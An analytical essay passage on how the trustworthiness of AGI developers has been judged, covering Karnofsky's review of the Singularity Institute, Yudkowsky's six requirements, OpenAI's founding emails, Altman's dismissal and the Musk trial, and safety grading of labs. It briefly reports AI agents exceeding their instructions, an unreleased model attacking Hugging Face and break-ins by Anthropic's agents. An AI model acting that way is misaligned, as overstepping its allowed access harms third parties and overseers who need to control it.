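Conscience may not have been the only reason. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and after July OpenAI had good commercial reasons to avoid another scandal. A selfish but well-calibrated company might have made the same decision. Companies that delay releases can also have very different opinions about the danger. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

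Cancelling a release also does not prevent all accidents. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face had never been released. The important decision was whether to train it and test it with reduced safeguards, and outsiders seldom hear about such decisions until something has gone wrong.

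## How developers' trustworthiness has been judged

Outsiders who can't see a company's decisions have to judge the people who make them, usually by their reputation, their promises and what former colleagues say about them. People who worried about AGI were already judging one another this way before anyone had a system worth launching.

### "Mostly harmless"

Early in 2010 a LessWrong member asked for advice to pass on to a friend who was about to start programming an AI and was unlikely to listen to anyone who told him not to. In the thread, *Advice for AI makers*, people soon turned to Goertzel, then the Singularity Institute's director of research. One commenter had just read his account of Webmind, a company that had tried to build an AGI, with 130 employees at its peak, and had run out of money in the dot-com crash. Goertzel had also been helping a friend, Hugo de Garis, build an AI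 at Xiamen University with a Chinese government grant. The commenter asked how the Institute could persuade anybody to give up building AGI while its own research director was helping a government build one.

Yudkowsky, judging by the surrounding comments, replied that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was "mostly harmless". Someone asked how much of this harmlessness was perceived impotence and how much was an approximately sane way of thinking. The answer was "Wholly perceived impotence."

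A developer can be harmless because he is unlikely to build an AGI or because any AGI he built would probably be safe. For example, one developer might have a 0.01% chance of building an AGI that would certainly be disastrous, while another has a 10% chance of building one that carries a 0.1% risk of disaster. Each creates a 0.01% risk of disaster. If better computers and more money raise both developers' chances of building an AGI to 50%, the first creates a 50% risk and the second a 0.05% risk.

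A commenter made much the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that expecting Goertzel to fail did not justify employing him as research director while he tried. The commenter wondered whether an institute with such lax standards was itself an existential risk. Someone else suggested that Goertzel's post at the Institute might reduce the money he raised for other risky developers, though nobody offered evidence either way.

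Reputation seems to have played a part in the appointment. Another participant quoted a complaint from the Institute's side that critics had objected to Yudkowsky's lack of academic credentials, but that nothing had changed after the Institute installed Professor Goertzel. By that October, Goertzel was describing himself as an adviser to the Institute, in an essay rejecting its Scary Idea.

Goertzel has not built an AGI since, so "mostly harmless" was a good forecast. But the Institute would have said the same of any developer it expected to fail, however careful.

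### A charity evaluator examines the Institute

Donors also had a practical reason to judge the Institute. In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. Two years later, he gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, beginning with three objections to the Institute's argument.

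Karnofsky first imagined that the Institute had built an AGI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He thought the chance of disaster would still be above 90%, because complex plans usually fail unless people can test them and adjust, and the Institute meant to rely entirely on an untested theory. His argument is close to the independence claim, and he was using it against the people who had done most to spread that claim.

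His second objection was that the Institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky described a tool as a program that calculates which action would best achieve some result and reports its calculation to a person. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. An agent makes the same kind of calculation and carries out the action itself. Since almost all software could run as a tool, he expected AGI could too, and he thought this would be much safer.

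He also thought the Institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions about how AI would develop. He considered it over 90% likely that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up looking irrelevant, unimportant or essentially meaningless.

Karnofsky then asked whether the Institute was the kind of organisation to bet on. He had seen no impressive outsider endorse its specific views, not even its well-known supporters Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. It had passed up chances to test itself by achieving something that sceptics would have to recognise. Its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, but he knew of no compelling evidence for this. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but compared them to sensible essays about basketball, which don't show that their author can play. He also cited the theft of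 $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, equal to 22% of its budget for the year.

Karnofsky liked the staff's sincere wish to help the world and their preference for being right over being polite. In effect, he rated their values and honesty highly and their calibration poorly. Several of his complaints concerned competence, which is not part of character, although an incompetent organisation can cause an accident as easily as a dishonest one. He advised donors who cared about such risks to set their money aside for a better organisation.

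Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky said this response counted significantly in the Institute's favour. In the discussion afterwards, a reader said that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an independent audit. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper to get its accounts into a state an auditor would sign off on. Yudkowsky added that the board had disclosed the theft even though it expected donors to punish it for doing so.

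Yudkowsky also replied to the argument about tools, saying that people may be unable to check a tool's advice and would then have to take it on trust. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, for example, people might be unable to confirm that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. The Institute pointed out that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

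The Institute was right on this point. The systems that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were agents developed by one of the leading companies. Karnofsky had considered that people might choose agents to gain power quickly, but he had expected tools to be the normal form of AI. His third objection has held up better, because companies now train neural networks instead of writing goals into them, and the Institute's early theory of Friendliness has so far had little application to such systems.

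### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky kept questioning the Institute after it became MIRI. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), records that he met MIRI's staff in 2013 with two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, and again in 2014. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the 2013 meeting, he asked whether the research was likely to directly affect how AI turned out, and whether MIRI's strategy was aimed at the right people.

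Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, described moving from scepticism to supporting work on the dangers of advanced AI. Since first hearing of the alignment problem in 2007, he had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise were concerned about it. He had guessed that they had strong reasons they weren't bothering to explain, including the distinction between tools and agents. After getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how people received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he concluded that no academic field contained the relevant expertise, so he could infer very little from the experts' silence.

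He had also been pessimistic about projects that could not learn by trial and error. The history of philanthropy persuaded him that people sometimes achieve a great deal through reasoning and reflection alone, though he still thought many in the effective altruism movement undervalued feedback. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

The 2012 review was therefore weakest where it relied on reputation. A lack of endorsements is a bad sign if qualified people have examined an argument and rejected it, but hardly anybody had examined this one. The complaints about money, publications and self-testing did not depend on what the experts thought, so they could be right even if Karnofsky was wrong about the danger.

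### Why OpenAI's founders distrusted Google

Others acted on their distrust by starting OpenAI. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded with Demis Hassabis. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

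Another email from the lawsuit, sent in September 2017, shows the founders distrusting one another. Sutskever, writing for himself and his colleague Greg Brockman, reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship and that Musk feared Hassabis might create one. He objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make Musk the dictator instead. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since Altman's stated reasons kept changing.

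In these two emails the founders were judging power and intentions. They worried about what Google or Hassabis might do with AGI, but didn't describe anything Hassabis had done wrong. Anyone close to building AGI could have attracted the same suspicion, and by the second email, a little over two years after the first, Sutskever and Brockman were directing it at Musk.

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017, Yudkowsky (2022) gave a more specific reason for distrusting Google's leadership. He credited Larry Page with the decent belief that it would be wrong to mistreat a sentient being for being made of silicon. But according to Yudkowsky, Page also expected AGI to be friendly automatically and was liable to regard alignment as an attempt to keep AI in chains. If this is accurate, Page's good values might have led him to obstruct safety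 work.

Yudkowsky was just as critical of Musk, who as of December 2015 apparently wanted to give away the code of superhumanly capable AI. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hassabis had been trying to build a large enough lead to be careful, until Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race". This is hard to test because nobody can know what Hassabis would have done with the lead.

### Six requirements for a good project

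Yudkowsky had complained for some time that researchers who wanted to help humanity had no AGI project to join. When an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like, he listed six requirements, with several grades for each. The table gives the lowest grade for each and the one he considered adequate.

| Requirement | "Token" | "Adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in control don't oppose the very idea of aligning AGI or want one in every household | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
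| Closure | Staff can avoid publishing a discovery, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | A major government can't quietly steal the code without an exceptional effort |
| Commitment to the common good | The leaders don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge | The leaders aim for something like what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding harm first |
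| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically do what its boss wants | A technical leader who can invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | There is enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | The project has a two-year lead over everyone else |

The demand for secrecy comes from Yudkowsky's expectation that a project would have an AGI for at least a year before it could safely use the system to prevent other people from building a dangerous one. In his scenario, anyone who obtained the code during that year could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. Even if only the main ideas leaked, a careless team might be able to build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. OpenAI, by contrast, had set out to share its work with everyone.

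Commitment to the common good matters in this scenario because the first AGI would be too weak to defend itself against an unrestricted superintelligence. Its owners would therefore have to supervise everyone else's use of AGI closely, which would give them a veto over whatever came later. If they refused to give rights to minds running on computers, for instance, the refusal could be permanent.

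He thought a project had to be adequate in every respect. If a project with good secrecy merged with one with poor secrecy, he would give the combined project the lower grade. This standard is severe, because a project with an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the six requirements has only a 12% chance of meeting them all.

He considered alignment mindset the hardest to obtain, because people who lack it can't recognise it in others. They may not be able to tell a researcher with useful fears from a manager who makes empty statements about safety. He concluded that a new project started by a rich person, company or government would almost always lack it. He said that avoiding this outcome would essentially require trusting him or Soares, though he did not rule out a project whose technical work was led by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

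An outsider can check whether strangers are wandering through the building much more easily than a requirement that Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone except himself and a few others can recognise. He may have been right, since patients also need other surgeons to judge a surgeon's skill. But patients can ask about a surgeon's past results, and nobody had a record of aligning AGIs. Karnofsky's remark about basketball essays also applies here.

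In 2017 Yudkowsky judged that OpenAI was behind DeepMind in several respects but had significantly better safety research. He did not think any of that research would apply to serious AGI. He suggested getting a serious contender out of OpenAI by screening its researchers and founding a separate organisation with those who passed. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees did something similar when they founded Anthropic in 2021, though Yudkowsky did not screen them.

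### Altman's dismissal

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). He returned within days, after staff protested.

Altman's return is poor evidence about whether he had been candid. The staff knew him better than the public did, but they had jobs and shares that depended on the company's future. In March 2024 WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI had hired to investigate, found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board but that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders could not see what the lawyers had considered.

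OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. In Yudkowsky's terms, trustworthy command means control in practice as well as in law, and the episode showed that the board had only legal control. This matters whether or not the board was right about Altman, because the same weakness would prevent it from removing a chief executive who should be dismissed.

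In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a long investigation into whether Altman could be trusted. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk's lawyers referred to it in court when they tried to portray Altman as dishonest. The article may have led readers to evidence they had not seen, but a lawyer does not add to that evidence by repeating it.

### What the trial established

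Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He accused them of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a non-profit and then enriching themselves by attaching a business to it. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. The trial began on 27 April 2026 in Oakland, California.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony about safety in a recorded deposition. According to Harrison Dupré, who relied on another outlet's report, Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had told the truth, she said "no".

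Murati made this allegation under oath, but she now runs a competing company. It deserves more attention than general complaints about Altman's character because somebody could check it against the lawyers' recollections and the company's records. If it is true, it also shows how dishonesty could cause an accident, since a false assurance of this kind can remove a safeguard without anybody deciding to take a risk.

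Engadget reports that Murati had also testified, more broadly, that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the complete opposite. Asked whether he was honest, Altman answered, "I believe so", and then changed his answer to "yes". When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had repeatedly called Altman deceptive, he replied, "I have heard people say that." He said several times that he had not seen the former employees' testimony.

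Altman also complained about Musk's character, saying that Musk had "abandoned us" and had not really cared about the things Altman thought he cared about, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a non-profit for ever, and that Musk sued because he was losing control. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

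The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit* quotes her saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Musk's lawyers planned to appeal.

The verdict was about dates, and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had lied or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk correctly said that they had not ruled on the merits, but he immediately added that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the verdict did not establish. OpenAI's lawyer claimed that the verdict confirmed Musk's lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, but it did not establish that either.

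The trial did put accusations on the record from people who had worked with Altman and could be prosecuted for lying. iTnews reports that several witnesses called him a liar. Their accusations should count for more if they were speaking from separate experiences. Suppose an observer thinks a hypothetical executive is 20% likely to be seriously dishonest, and that a colleague in a bitter dispute would call a dishonest executive a liar 40% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time. One accusation should raise the observer's estimate to 50%. A second, independent accusation should raise it to 80%, but if the second colleague is repeating the first, it should stay at 50%. The former OpenAI directors who testified had decided together to dismiss Altman, so their accounts are not fully independent.

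### Anthropic, report cards and audits

People who agree about the danger of AGI often disagree about how trustworthy Anthropic is. Its critics point out that it withdrew its promise to pause, and that it has become one of the fastest competitors despite being founded by people worried about AI. Its defenders answer that it explained the change publicly, disclosed break-ins by its own agents and gave METR's evaluators access to its work.

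Both descriptions are accurate, and they concern different qualities. A company can be honest about its intentions and still be unreliable, if its intentions change when a promise becomes hard to keep. Anyone who had counted on the promise to pause benefited from being told that it no longer held, but less than they would have benefited from the pause. The defenders can reply that it would be stubborn to keep a promise that no longer reduces the risk. Their argument depends on whether a pause by one company would have helped, which is a question about competition rather than Anthropic's sincerity.

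Critics would have reason to think better of Anthropic if it gave up a valuable release that its rivals were not giving up, and defenders would have reason to worry if METR complained that the company had hidden an important finding. Most people currently judge the company on less direct evidence, or else know some of its staff. The field is small enough that Amodei, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky all took part in the 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy, long before Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were judging Amodei's company or its competitors. Knowing the people involved can give someone information that outsiders lack, but it can also make them reluctant to use it.

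The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts compared eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling AGI. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the others were in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe.

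An index of this kind makes the judges give reasons, and it lets readers see where a company falls short. But a company with good documents can outscore one with good habits. Averaging also hides things. A company with an A in five areas and an F in the sixth would average a B+, while on Yudkowsky's rule it would fail. If the F were for catastrophe prevention, his rule would be the better guide. (Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and also led an early investment in Anthropic. This does not show bias, since the panel decides the grades, but readers should know it.)

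Evaluators with access like METR's could find out things that no questionnaire reveals. If an executive said that the lawyers had approved a shortcut, an evaluator could ask the lawyers before the release instead of waiting for a trial. The evaluator would not need to know whether the executive is a good person. Such evaluations have limits similar to those of the financial audit that the Singularity Institute lacked in 2012. An auditor could have told donors where their money went, but not whether the theory of Friendliness was sound.

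### Did founding rivals make anyone safer?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could each justify their founding by pointing to an earlier company's failings. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, so they started a competitor. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk started xAI, which SAN describes as a direct competitor to OpenAI.

A safer rival reduces the overall risk only if its chance of finishing first lowers the risk by more than the extra haste raises it. Suppose an existing company's AGI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe and a new company's would carry 10%. If each is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 20%. If competition then adds 5 points to both companies' risks, the average is 25%. If it adds 10 points, the average is 30%, the same as without the new company, and if it adds more than that, the new company has increased the risk.

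The founders also have to estimate how much safer they would be than the existing company, and few people are in a worse position to judge that. If they are wrong and their own AGI would carry a 30% risk as well, any extra haste does harm with no benefit. Their successors may not share their caution. OpenAI's founders were accusing one another of wanting too much control less than two years after they announced the company.

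There were benefits. Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI's creation was a disaster, admitted that by 2017 it was doing better safety research than DeepMind. Anthropic says that rivals followed its first safety policy. But OpenAI, which was set up to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, helped start the race that its founders now say is dangerous, and one founder went to court to remove another. The case that OpenAI's founding reduced the risk is weak, though the size of the harm is unknown because nobody can know how the years since 2015 would have gone without it.

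People who distrust an AGI developer can respond without starting a competitor. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who wanted an adequate lead could merge with DeepMind or persuade Hassabis to publish less. In his review of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky declined to recommend it, explained why, and listed what would change his mind. The review put pressure on the Institute without giving anyone a reason to build AGI faster, though it doesn't account for all of the improvements, because Muehlhauser was already working on some of the faults Karnofsky described.
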